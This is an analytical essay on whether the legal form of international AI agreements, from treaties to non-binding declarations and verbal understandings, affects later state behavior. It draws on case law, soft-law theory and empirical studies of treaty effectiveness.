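# Does the legal form of international AI texts change later state behavior?

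## What legal form means and how follow-through is measured

Since 2019 governments have agreed on many international texts about artificial intelligence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted a Recommendation on AI in May of that year. Later texts include a UNESCO recommendation, statements by G7 leaders, declarations from a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, a code of conduct for AI companies, and a treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. By then an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General had described "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" (quoted in Natorski 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*), though companies and industry groups wrote many of them. Most of the texts that governments have agreed on are soft law, meaning non-binding texts that are meant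 to guide conduct and that states treat as more than talk.

The legal form of an international AI text is the kind of instrument it is and whether it is binding, meaning that it creates duties under international law. A non-binding text creates only a political expectation, so a government that ignores it may lose face but breaks no law. It is hard to tell whether this difference changes what governments later do, mainly because a government that keeps a promise might have done the same thing without it.

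### The forms, from treaties to verbal reports

A treaty is an agreement by which states take on duties under international law. Typically they sign it first and ratify it later, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament, and the treaty then binds the states that have ratified. The Council of Europe's convention is the first devoted to AI. (The European Union's AI Act also binds many states at once, but it is legislation, made by a union that has its own parliament and courts.)

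At the OECD and UNESCO, a recommendation is a non-binding text that the organisation adopts under its own rules. Those rules can attach procedures to it, such as regular reporting by governments, which give it more substance than its name suggests. The OECD uses the term "adherent" for any state or body that has formally accepted one of its recommendations, whether or not it is a member of the organisation.

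States endorse a declaration by name, as governments did at Bletchley, but it creates no legal duty. A communiqué is the agreed statement that leaders or ministers issue at the end of a meeting, in the name of the whole group and usually without signatures. A chair's summary, or chair's statement, is the responsibility of the host alone. The other participants need not have agreed to every line, so it is good evidence of what the host took from the meeting but weaker evidence of what anyone else accepted. A code of conduct is a list of practices that governments ask companies or other organisations to follow voluntarily, and the governments promise little in it themselves.

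Below all of these is an understanding that the public knows only from an official's description. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account used a broader phrase: the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (quoted in Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

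The scope of the understanding is unclear because there is no text. Bessent gave two versions of it in a single interview. In the first, humans take part in any military decision that an AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Software that picks targets for one artillery battery would fall under the first version and probably outside the second, and outsiders cannot tell which version Xi accepted. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, over a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

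Even a thin written record makes follow-through easier to check. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Chinese state media published a numbered list, which China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces. Some items are ceremonial, such as one about the two countries having been allies in the Second World War, but each has fixed wording that a reader can compare with later events.

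### How international law decides whether a text binds

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as an agreement between states "in written form and governed by international law", in one document or several, "whatever its particular designation". States call their treaties conventions, charters, covenants, protocols, pacts or simply agreements, but the term "has no legal significance in itself", according to the textbook chapter *The Law of Treaties*. The test is whether the parties expressed a will to be bound.

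The Convention covers only written agreements, so it does not apply to the Shenzhen understanding. Under Article 3, an unwritten agreement may still have legal force on other grounds, but a state that wanted to rely on one would first have to prove what the leaders had agreed. For written texts, the difficulty is deciding whether they are "governed by international law". Two cases show how judges have handled this question.

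In the first, the International Court of Justice (1978) had to decide what legal effect a press communiqué had. Greece and Turkey disputed the continental shelf of the Aegean Sea. Their prime ministers met in Brussels on 31 May 1975 and gave journalists a joint communiqué, without signatures or initials, which recorded their decision that the Court should resolve the shelf question. In August 1976 Greece filed a case on its own, arguing among other things that the communiqué had already given Turkey's consent. Turkey replied that a communiqué is not an agreement under international law, and that if it were, Turkey would have had to ratify it.

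The judges rejected the Turkish argument about form. They knew of no rule that might prevent a joint communiqué from being an international agreement to submit a dispute to a court. Whether this one was such an agreement depended on "its actual terms" and on the circumstances in which the two governments had drawn it up. On those grounds the Court found, by twelve votes to two, that it had no jurisdiction over Greece's case. In the diplomatic notes of the preceding months, Turkey had spoken of going to the Court jointly, after negotiations and under a special agreement that would define the questions. The communiqué itself brought forward a meeting of experts, which is hard to reconcile with an immediate and unconditional acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Greece had also never invoked the communiqué as a complete basis for a case before filing. The Court left open what other effects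 the communiqué might have between the two governments.

The International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions* (1994), usually known as *Qatar v. Bahrain*, concerned a document headed "Minutes" that the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had signed at Doha in December 1990. In it they reaffirmed earlier commitments, gave the Saudi king until the following May to find a settlement, and set out how the dispute could go to the Court after that. Bahrain argued that the document was only a record of negotiations. Its foreign minister said that he had never thought he was making a legal commitment for his country, that Bahrain's constitution would not have let him make one, and that he had been prepared to sign only a statement recording a political understanding.

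The Court held that the minutes were an international agreement because they listed commitments to which the governments had consented, and did not merely summarise a discussion. The judges found it unnecessary to consider what the minister had intended. Having signed such a text, he could not afterwards say that he had meant only a political understanding. Qatar had waited six months before applying to register the minutes with the United Nations, but this did not help Bahrain. An unregistered treaty is still binding, although a party may not invoke it before a UN organ.

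The two judgments treat intentions slightly differently. In 1978 the Court interpreted the text in light of months of diplomatic correspondence and concluded that the prime ministers had not intended an immediate commitment; in 1994 it set aside a minister's stated intention. One way to reconcile them is that the Court looked first at the terms in both cases, and only the Doha minutes were specific enough to settle the question. For anyone drafting a text on AI, a modest title therefore gives little protection against legal duties. Governments that want to avoid such duties do better to write in the text that it is voluntary or non-binding, and to use "should" or "intend to" where a treaty would use "shall".

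### Obligation, precision and delegation

International commitments differ in more than whether they are binding. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides the most commonly used vocabulary for these differences, which has three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the state, so that others may judge its behaviour by the rules and procedures of international law. Precision is how unambiguously the rules define the conduct they require, permit or forbid. Delegation means that states have given an outside body, such as a court, the power to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes over them, and in some cases make new ones.

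Obligation, precision and delegation are all matters of degree, and each can vary without the others. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is strong on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The ozone regime changed along one dimension at a time. The Vienna Convention of 1985 bound its parties to commitments in general language that sometimes only urged action, and the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules two years later. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Cold War blocs agreed principles for security in Europe, was moderately precise, although its drafters stated that it was not legally binding. The Group of 7 is at the bottom of the paper's table of examples, low on all three.

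In AI, too, a binding commitment can be harder to check than a non-binding one. Each party to the Council of Europe's convention undertakes to "adopt or maintain" appropriate measures, so a state could ratify it without changing any laws and argue that its existing measures were appropriate. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies made a non-binding pledge to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, and anyone could check on the day that summit opened which companies had done so.

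Abbott and colleagues ordered their table by weighting obligation most heavily, then delegation, then precision, and they asked readers to treat the ranking as indicative. The ranking of AI texts from treaty down to verbal report is also only indicative, because it follows legal weight. A recommendation with a working reporting procedure may influence a ministry more than a treaty whose terms existing law already satisfies. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition of legalization because including it would have made it impossible to ask whether legalization increases compliance. They also separated form from content, since a conference declaration and a treaty could have the same substance and still be very different instruments.

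### Four things that people call success

When an official says that an international text on AI has worked, they may mean any of four different things. In a hypothetical case, thirty governments sign a declaration in which each promises to open a public institute within two years to test AI models before companies release them.

Uptake means signing, joining, quoting or copying a text. All thirty governments show uptake on the first day just by signing. If one of them, Arland, later cites the declaration in its national AI strategy, that also counts as uptake, even though Arland still has no institute.

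Follow-through means doing what the text said would be done. In the two years since signing, ten of the thirty signatories, including Arland, have opened an institute, but this count doesn't show why they did so.

Compliance is conduct that matches a text, whatever caused it. At the deadline, twenty-four of the thirty signatories have an institute, so the compliance rate is 80 per cent, even though fourteen of them were running one before anyone drafted the declaration. A country that refused to sign but runs an institute also complies in this sense.

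The effect of a text is the difference between what a state did and what it would have done without the text, or with the same text in another form. Seven of the ten new institutes had a budget and an opening date before their governments signed. That leaves three of the thirty countries, or 10 per cent, where the text may have made the difference. This estimate is uncertain. The effect would be smaller if a scandal at home would have led Arland to open an institute anyway. It would be larger if one of the seven planned institutes survived a spending round only because the minister could point to an international promise. Both 80 per cent and roughly 10 per cent are accurate figures for the same thirty countries.

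In a real example from US-China diplomacy, the two presidents stated on the September 2026 list that they "intend to attend" each other's summits. Trump went to the one in Shenzhen in November, and Xi is due at the G20 in Miami in mid-December. Trump's attendance is weak evidence that the statement affected what he did, because leaders who write such a sentence have usually already decided to go.

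The nuclear promise that Joe Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 is more telling. RBC-Ukraine's *Biden and Xi agree* quotes the White House as saying that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the agreement did not come from any concern that either country was about to hand such control to AI. On his account, both governments were already doing what they affirmed, so they complied from the first day with no visible change in conduct. The statement may still have been useful as a reassurance or as a barrier against a later change of policy, but a change that it prevented could not be measured.

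### Why states that choose a form distort the comparison

Suppose the promise about testing institutes also exists as a treaty with the same wording, and ten states have ratified it. At the deadline all ten have an institute, so compliance is 100 per cent under the treaty, compared with 80 per cent under the declaration. The gap exists because nearly all the states that ratified were going to have an institute anyway. Nine of the ten had one, or the money for one, before they ratified. That leaves one institute in ten to credit to the treaty, the same 10 per cent as under the declaration.

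States choose which texts to join, and in which form, partly by what they already intend to do. This selection effect can distort comparisons between legal forms in either direction. If governments ratify only treaties that require no change in their behavior, treaties will look more effective than they are. If governments insist on treaties where they most expect each other to cheat, and use declarations where their interests already agree, treaties will show the worse record even though they may be doing more good. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal 2000) gives reasons to expect the choice of form to depend on circumstances. Softer arrangements are easier to achieve, intrude less on sovereignty, help governments handle uncertainty, and make compromise easier between states that want different things. Difficult and easy cases will therefore not be spread evenly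 among the forms.

China's conduct in 2024 shows how much the choice of forum can mislead researchers. In September, a summit on military AI in Seoul, attended by nearly 100 countries, adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign it, according to an AFP report in Fortune (2024). Two months later, in Lima, Xi affirmed much the same principle with Biden. A researcher counting endorsements would have listed China as a holdout in September and as committed in November, though by Sullivan's account neither side had been about to change its practice. The United States was also affirming a rule it had already adopted. According to GZERO Media, the Biden administration had written it into a national security memorandum a month before Lima. GZERO also describes months of Chinese reluctance to make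 a public declaration, so what changed in Beijing was its willingness to state the principle publicly.

The closest thing to an experiment is to compare how states behave under texts with the same wording but different legal forms, since differences in content then can't explain differences in behavior. AI offers one near case, the OECD's 2019 principles, which the G20 took over within weeks. But the value of the comparison depends on how similar the two groups of states are, and when a country belongs to both, nobody can tell which text it was following.

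Another approach is to follow one state before and after it accepts a text, or before and after a non-binding promise becomes binding. This removes differences between countries, but it doesn't separate the effect of the text from the effects of other events in the same months. Such events are common in AI, where a new model or a change of government can alter policy faster than a treaty can. Comparing the state with a similar one that did not accept the text helps, because changes common to both can be discounted.

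If a text commits governments to something specific and new by a fixed date, and budgets, bills and ministry plans from before the signing contain no sign of it, then doing it on time is good evidence that the text had an effect. On its own, this doesn't show whether the text's legal form mattered. To show that, governments that promised the same act in a weaker or stronger kind of text would have to have failed to do it. Internal papers can help, such as a cabinet memorandum that gives a treaty obligation as the reason for a bill, although ministers also cite international commitments to justify what they wanted to do anyway.

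The precision of a text largely determines whether any of these tests is possible. Outsiders can check whether a state kept a dated promise to publish a document. The Shenzhen understanding has no agreed wording and sets no date, and the conduct it concerns takes place inside two military chains of command, so outsiders could not even tell whether either side complied. Most AI texts fall between these two cases, and they are few and recent. Scholars of arms control, trade, the environment and human rights have had hundreds of agreements and several decades of evidence to study, and they have tried to correct for selection directly.

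## Binding and non-binding agreements compared outside AI

Legal scholars and political scientists have good accounts of why governments choose binding or non-binding agreements, but far fewer tests of what happens afterwards. The results of those tests conflict, partly because some researchers measured whether governments kept their promises and others measured whether the underlying problem got smaller.

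### Why governments choose non-binding texts

In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) compare agreements between governments with those between companies. Companies may sign a letter of intent that neither side can enforce in court, but they rarely make the final deal unenforceable. Governments routinely do, and Guzman and Meyer offer four explanations.

Some agreements only solve a coordination problem. If every government wants a common rule and cares little which one, none gains by departing from the rule once they have chosen it. A treaty would add paperwork but hardly improve compliance. Guzman and Meyer consider this the least significant of their four explanations for why states use non-binding agreements.

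The "loss avoidance" explanation depends on a difference between international penalties and commercial damages. When one company pays another damages, the second gains what the first loses. When a state loses its reputation as a reliable partner, the state it wronged gains nothing, and retaliation hurts both sides. Breaking a treaty brings heavier penalties of this kind than breaking a declaration, so treaties deter more violations, but each violation that still happens does more damage.

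The expected loss from a violation is *p*(*H* + *S*), where *p* is the chance of a violation, *H* is the harm it does to the two states together, and *S* is their joint loss from the penalties that follow. As an invented example, suppose *H* is 10. Under a declaration, with a 30 per cent chance of a violation and *S* at 1, the expected loss is 3.3. Under a treaty, *S* rises to 8 and the chance falls to 20 per cent, so the expected loss is 3.6 and the declaration is better for the two governments. If the treaty cut the chance to 10 per cent, the loss would be 1.8 and the treaty would be better. On this theory, governments sometimes choose soft law knowing that they will break it more often, so a worse compliance record for declarations would not prove that choosing them was a mistake.

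Guzman and Meyer call their next explanation the delegation theory, though it doesn't involve courts or monitors. A state may break a rule to cheat or to push its partners towards a better rule. Soft law reduces the consequences of breaking a rule for either reason. This can be worthwhile if governments expect the current rule to become outdated and are content for one state or a group of states to lead the revision. Rules for a technology that changes every few months are an obvious candidate for soft law.

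The last explanation is what they call international common law, in which tribunals and international organisations publish interpretations of binding rules. These interpretations bind at most the parties to a dispute, but they shape what every other state expects compliance to involve. Governments that want deeper cooperation can set up such a body and obtain interpretations that reluctant states never agreed to. This has little bearing on AI so far because there are few binding international rules on AI to interpret.

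Abbott and Snidal also count uncertainty among the reasons for softer law, but they argue that governments that choose it give up two advantages of a precise, binding rule with an outside interpreter. Such a rule leaves less room for "self-serving autointerpretation", in which a government reads its own promise in its own favour, and it gives the government more to lose by breaking that promise.

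Kal Raustiala, another legal scholar, argued in 2005 that making an agreement binding can weaken its substance. Negotiators bargain over how much change an agreement demands and how closely anyone checks compliance, as well as over whether it binds. A government worried about breaking a legal duty can insist on an easier duty or weaker monitoring before it signs. Those who hold out for a treaty may therefore get one that demands little change.

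In an essay reprinted as the Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015), Daniel Bodansky argues that an agreement's effectiveness depends on how ambitious it is, how many states join and how far they comply. Binding form probably helps compliance, but it can reduce ambition and participation. The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol partly because its emission targets were binding and the Senate would not have consented. Bodansky thinks far fewer countries would have offered emissions pledges under the Copenhagen Accord if the pledges had been legally binding.

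His best evidence that form matters is that governments negotiate treaties more carefully than political texts, which would be irrational if binding form made no difference. This is a fair argument, but the caution is evidence of what governments expect, and they could be wrong about how much a treaty will later constrain them.

### How American officials choose

The fullest data on the choice between binding and non-binding agreements come from the United States. For *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway assembled more than 800 joint statements and communiqués and more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements. Many of the formal agreements were not public, so the three law professors filed 23 freedom-of-information requests and sued three departments to get them. Binding agreements declined over the same decades. Bill Clinton's administration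 sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, and Barack Obama's sent about five. The count of non-binding texts is incomplete, especially for older years, so it is better evidence that their number rose than of how fast it rose.

The non-binding texts are drafted with surprisingly little care about their legal status. State Department lawyers advise negotiators to keep "shall" and "agree" out of non-binding documents, but 45 per cent of the formal non-binding agreements contain "shall", as do 31 per cent of those expressly labelled non-binding. The lawyers also warn against "will", which 84 per cent of the joint statements use. In the Doha minutes case, a foreign minister was held to have signed a treaty without realising it. After that case, there seems to be a real risk that such wording will make a text binding, at least if it has no disclaimer.

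Bradley and colleagues also interviewed officials about why they choose binding or non-binding form. A deputy director at the Environmental Protection Agency said that her office mostly prefers non-binding texts because it lacks dedicated funding, and if the money disappears, "we aren't bound to carry it out". An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission preferred binding information-sharing arrangements because they put more emphasis on the commitment. A State Department lawyer said that the government had chosen binding form when "they wanted the country to pay attention to the agreement". Antitrust officials use non-binding memorandums with China, India and Russia, where they know their counterparts less well, and may move to a binding agreement later. Sometimes the partner decides the form, as when George W. Bush proposed a non-binding arms reduction deal and Vladimir Putin insisted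 on a binding one. Agencies in Canada, Australia and India often cannot sign a binding text without going to a higher level of government, which can take years.

These interviews show that the selection effect runs in both directions within one government. The environmental agency puts its least certain promises into non-binding texts, while officials who doubt that a partner will pay attention put some of the hardest cases into binding agreements.

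Non-binding texts were also attractive because Congress did not have to see them. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive to send Congress its international agreements other than treaties, and the State Department read this as covering only binding ones. Congress changed the law in December 2022, and the change took effect in September 2023. The State Department must now also report and publish any non-binding text that "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy, or that the chair or ranking member of either foreign affairs committee requests in writing. It must report to Congress monthly and publish each text within 120 days after it becomes operative. The Comptroller General audits the system.

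The rule has wide exemptions. Hathaway points out in *Nonbinding International Agreements* that it excludes non-binding agreements made by the Defense Department, the armed services and the intelligence agencies. A text on military AI that the Pentagon concluded under its own authority would therefore be exempt. Texts on civilian model testing or export policy are more likely to be covered if they are significant enough.

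### How a text could change conduct

A treaty usually needs a legislature's approval. The vote helps other governments judge how broad the support is, and it makes a later reversal more awkward. It can also produce statutes and budget lines that officials carry out whether or not they remember that the duty came from a treaty.

Only binding texts give full access to the courts. Domestic judges may be able to apply a treaty directly, or the law that implements it, and an international tribunal may have jurisdiction over a dispute. Governments can also cite a treaty to defend their own policies. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* gives the example of Uruguay, which relied on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty when it defended a tobacco control measure before a tribunal. The treaty made it easier for the government to do something it already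 wanted to do.

Reputation and the threat of retaliation encourage states to comply with both treaties and non-binding agreements, but probably more strongly with treaties. If governments take legal promises more seriously than political ones, they will also judge breaches of them more harshly. International law has rules on when a state may withdraw from a treaty and which countermeasures its partners may take, but no equivalent rules for declarations.

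Non-binding texts can work through learning, when officials meet, compare methods and take home a technique they had not considered. They can work through monitoring, since a published review embarrasses a government that lags behind, whether or not its promise was legally binding. They can also give domestic supporters of a commitment something to quote. The standard example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Its regular review conferences gave campaigners in the Soviet bloc a reason to organise and drew foreign attention to their governments' record.

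Legislators and regulators can also turn a non-binding international text into binding domestic law. American regulators based binding bank rules on the non-binding Basel Accords, and Congress passed the Clean Diamond Trade Act to implement the Kimberley Process, a non-binding scheme against conflict diamonds. So even if a binding domestic law had an effect, the international text behind it may not have needed to be binding.

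How well these softer routes work seems to depend on their design. In the late 1990s Dinah Shelton, a law professor, directed a three-year project for the American Society of International Law on soft law in human rights, the environment, arms control, and trade and finance. De Jonge Oudraat and Simmons (1999), in *Commitment and Compliance*, reported her preliminary findings. States complied more with specific commitments than with vague ones. They largely complied with the UN General Assembly's clearly defined resolutions on driftnet fishing, but much less with the vague Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Follow-up also mattered, and compliance was poor with the environmental norms of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, which had almost no follow-up and no member taking the lead. Promises to refrain from something worked better than promises to act. Calling a text a "Declaration"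 also appeared to raise expectations and improve compliance, a small effect of form separate from legal force.

These are judgments from about fifteen cases, and Shelton's team picked cases in which participants intended to make a genuine effort, which makes soft law look more effective than it is. The more useful finding is probably that soft law rarely stood alone. In the environmental cases it usually filled in the details of an existing treaty, and in human rights it usually came first and helped lead to one. AI looks more like human rights in this respect.

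Non-binding texts can also work against binding ones. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, use the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food to argue that governments unhappy with one set of rules will promote another elsewhere to undermine it. They expect this mostly where powerful states disagree about who gains. Negotiations over the non-binding text then turn into hard bargaining, while the binding text becomes less clear. More international texts on AI therefore do not necessarily put more pressure on states in the same direction.

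### Binding and non-binding agreements on European rivers

The most direct statistical comparison of binding and non-binding agreements is Köppel and Sprinz's *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?* (2019), which looks at sewage in European rivers that flow from one country into another. The upstream country has little reason to pay for cleaner water that its neighbour will enjoy, so cooperation is hard for the same reason on every river. This removes one of the usual objections to comparing agreements, that they address different kinds of problem.

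Köppel and Sprinz measured pollution by biological oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes use in five days to break down organic matter in the water. One or two milligrams per litre indicates a fairly clean river, and more than five a fairly polluted one. Untreated sewage is the main source, and treatment plants reduce it. They used only measuring stations within five kilometres of a border, on rivers with at least ten observations. This gave them up to 692 annual observations on 39 rivers between 1954 and 2007 and allowed them to analyse 15 binding and 9 non-binding agreements. Because regulation was rare before the late 1980s, the main tests cover 1990 to 2007.

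The method is a difference-in-differences estimate. In simplified form the equation is

quality = river effect + year effect + β × binding + δ × non-binding + controls,

where quality is minus the logarithm of oxygen demand, so that higher means cleaner. The river effect absorbs everything permanent about a stretch of river and the two countries on it. The year effect absorbs whatever changed across Europe in a given year. What remains is whether water improved more after an agreement than it did over the same years on rivers without one. The controls include river flow, upstream population density, income, democracy, trade and EU membership.

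In the version with all the controls (564 observations), β was 0.302 (standard error 0.089) and δ was −0.002 (standard error 0.051). If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a binding agreement went with about 26 per cent less oxygen demand, for example about 3.7 milligrams per litre instead of 5. A non-binding agreement went with almost no change. The result for binding agreements held when Köppel and Sprinz allowed for correlation among stations in the same basin or between the same two countries, and when they dropped the unregulated rivers.

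They then split each group by content, separating precise agreements that gave outsiders powers to monitor or settle disputes from vague ones that left things to the parties.

| Type of agreement | Estimate | Standard error | Implied fall in oxygen demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, precise and monitored | 0.354 | 0.147 | 30% |
| Binding, vague and unmonitored | 0.182 | 0.149 | 17% |
| Non-binding, precise and monitored | 0.129 | 0.179 | 12% |
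| Non-binding, vague and unmonitored | 0.037 | 0.108 | 4% |

Köppel and Sprinz predicted this order and take it as support for all their hypotheses, which seems too strong. The gap between precise binding and precise non-binding agreements is 0.225, and its standard error is about 0.23 if the two estimates are treated as independent, which is only roughly right. The gap is therefore quite compatible with no difference. The evidence for the broad comparison of binding with non-binding agreements is much stronger than that for the claim about which binding agreements work best.

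Another problem with the precise and monitored group is that every such binding agreement in the sample was on the Danube, so their effect cannot be estimated without that river. Comparing only the Danube with unregulated rivers changed the estimate for these agreements to −0.531, with a standard error of 0.661, which is too imprecise to establish even the direction of the effect.

The result outside the Danube also depends on how the agreements are classified. With the simple split into binding and non-binding, the estimated effect of binding agreements on these rivers is 0.354. With the four-way split, all the binding agreements on these rivers fall into the vague group, and the estimate drops to 0.159 and is no longer statistically significant. The two estimates should not differ this much, because they cover the same agreements and the same 345 observations.

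In another check, Köppel and Sprinz added a control for new water treatment plants, and precise and monitored binding agreements then appeared to make the water much worse. This result probably means little. Data on plants were scarce, so adding the control removed nearly half of the observations. More importantly, building plants is how an agreement would clean a river, so holding plants constant removes the effect that the test is meant to measure.

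Selection remains the main worry. The river effect removes permanent differences between rivers, but it does not account for when governments sign agreements. A government that has just decided to clean up its sewage may sign a treaty in the same year because it expects to meet the terms. In the 1990s several governments in Central and Eastern Europe were also preparing to join the EU, which requires new members to adopt its environmental rules. The controls cover EU membership but not the years of preparation before it. Köppel and Sprinz concede that the agreements explain very little of the total variation in water quality. Adding them to a model with only the physical variables and population raised the share explained from 77.1 to 77.4 per cent.

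### Contrary findings on farms and environmental regimes

Other environmental research is less favourable to binding form. Jon Birger Skjærseth studied how Norway carried out its international commitments to reduce nutrients from agriculture between 1987 and 2007. Agriculture was Norway's largest source of nitrogen, which washes into the sea and feeds algae. The early commitments came from non-binding ministerial declarations issued by the North Sea conferences. Köppel and Sprinz report his finding that adding binding commitments to these did not necessarily improve implementation. When conditions inside Norway were favourable, the non-binding commitments had a significant effect, even though the measures were costly and farmers resisted them.

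Skjærseth's study covers one country over twenty years, so he could trace a commitment through the ministries and see who opposed it, which a regression on 39 rivers can't do. He could also compare legal forms within the same country. But conditions in Norway changed over that period, and by his own account those changes mattered a great deal. The case therefore can't show what would have happened if the first promises had been binding from the start.

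Helmut Breitmeier, Arild Underdal and Oran Young compared environmental regimes more broadly in 2011. According to Köppel and Sprinz's summary, compliance with binding rules was at best marginally higher than with non-binding ones, and the non-binding rules did better at solving the problem. Both results make sense if Raustiala is right that states weaken an agreement's substance in exchange for making it binding. Almost every party will comply with a treaty that requires little beyond current practice, but the problem will stay about the same size. A harder non-binding target can reduce the problem even if many states miss it.

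Köppel and Sprinz suggest that their results differ from others' because they measured the state of the environment, while most researchers measured behaviour. That may explain some of the disagreement, but not the different result of Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, who also looked beyond compliance to whether the problem improved. Breitmeier and Young had reached a different conclusion in 2006, when they and Michael Zürn found that legalization made international institutions more effective. Binding form probably has no single effect across environmental policy, and one well-measured pollutant in one region is a narrow base for a general rule.

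### What 224 studies of treaties can and cannot settle

There is much more evidence on whether treaties work at all. Steven Hoffman led a ten-year project to collect every quantitative evaluation of a treaty between more than two countries, and published the results in 2022. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 evaluations. They then statistically pooled the estimates from the 82 higher-quality evaluations in a meta-analysis.

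In their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. It was associated with more child labour and no improvement in health. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic credit and then faced few consequences for ignoring it.

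Outside trade and finance, they found that enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. This conflicts with Shelton's conclusion that monitoring is crucial. Two points reduce the conflict but don't fully remove it. Shelton was judging soft-law cases, where no stronger tool was available, and a treaty can contain a monitoring clause that nobody uses.

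The pooling method also calls for some caution. Because the studies measured everything from trade flows to torture, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. A Z-statistic grows with the number of observations as well as the size of the effect, so it indicates how clearly a study detected an effect and much less about how large the effect was. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that some treaties may lack rigorous study rather than have failed.

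These evaluations compare countries in a treaty with countries outside it, or the years after a treaty with the years before, so they don't show whether treaties work better than declarations. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, for example, uses the trend in cigarette consumption before the treaty to estimate what would have happened without it. This tests whether adopting the treaty changed the trend, but not whether a non-binding WHO strategy with the same contents would have done as well. Testing that would require at least a second group of countries that had adopted such a strategy instead.

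The same holds for the project as a whole. Its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists planned comparisons by policy domain, enforcement mechanism, type of outcome and number of countries covered, all among international laws. Even if treaties mostly fail, this evidence does not show that declarations are the better choice; declarations might fail just as often. They might also be part of the baseline, because countries outside a treaty have often accepted a non-binding text on the same subject. A weak result for the treaty would then mean that it added little to the effect of the non-binding text.

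Two findings bear indirectly on soft law. Effects were smaller when more countries negotiated a treaty, possibly because drafters weaken a text to satisfy everyone, and that pressure applies to declarations too. Effects were also larger when researchers dated a treaty from its signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal process. If so, a declaration that ministers negotiate and endorse in public might have much of the same influence. Another possible explanation is that governments sign at about the time they were going to change anyway.

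### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

A dispute about monetary policy in the *American Political Science Review* centred on that possibility. Members of the International Monetary Fund could choose when to accept Article VIII of its founding agreement, which commits them not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions without the Fund's approval. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons reported that countries that had accepted this obligation were less likely to impose restrictions, and concluded that the legal commitment influenced them.

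Jana von Stein replied in 2005 with the article *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* The IMF had advised members to remove their restrictions before accepting Article VIII, and to be reasonably sure that they would not need them again soon. Acceptance therefore partly selected countries that were already ready and willing to comply, and their later good behaviour follows from that willingness.

Simmons had controlled for economic conditions. But no dataset includes a finance minister's private determination to keep payments open, which influences both the decision to accept and the policy afterwards. An ordinary regression therefore attributes the effect of that determination to the treaty. Von Stein built a statistical model that estimated the unmeasured influences on acceptance together with the later conduct. With that correction, most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared.

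Simmons and Daniel Hopkins argued in reply the same year that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out an effect. They also thought von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions about how the unseen influences are distributed. They instead matched countries that had accepted the commitment with similar countries that had not, and still found that it made a difference.

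The dispute is hard to settle because each side's method has a weakness that the other's avoids. Matching makes the two groups alike on everything researchers have measured, but it does not account for a minister's private intentions. Von Stein's correction tries to account for those intentions, but its results are only as reliable as its assumptions about what nobody observed.

Governments' private intentions can bias a comparison of binding and non-binding agreements in two ways, because they affect both whether a government makes a promise and whether that promise is binding. If governments that had already budgeted for a cleanup tended to choose binding agreements, the pattern that Köppel and Sprinz found on European rivers could appear even if neither kind of agreement changed anything. Nothing proves that this happened, but a regression on water samples can't rule it out.

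### Predictions for the AI cases

There are too few AI texts for a regression, but the theories and tests imply different outcomes after each text, and these can be checked against the record.

If parliaments and courts give binding form its force, the Council of Europe's convention on AI should have visible effects that the non-binding texts don't. Governments that ratify it should pass laws or make budget changes that they hadn't planned, and cite the treaty as the reason, while similar governments that don't ratify it should not. The trade-off that Raustiala describes implies that the treaty could instead be so accommodating that ratifying it requires no new law, and still attract fewer parties than the declarations.

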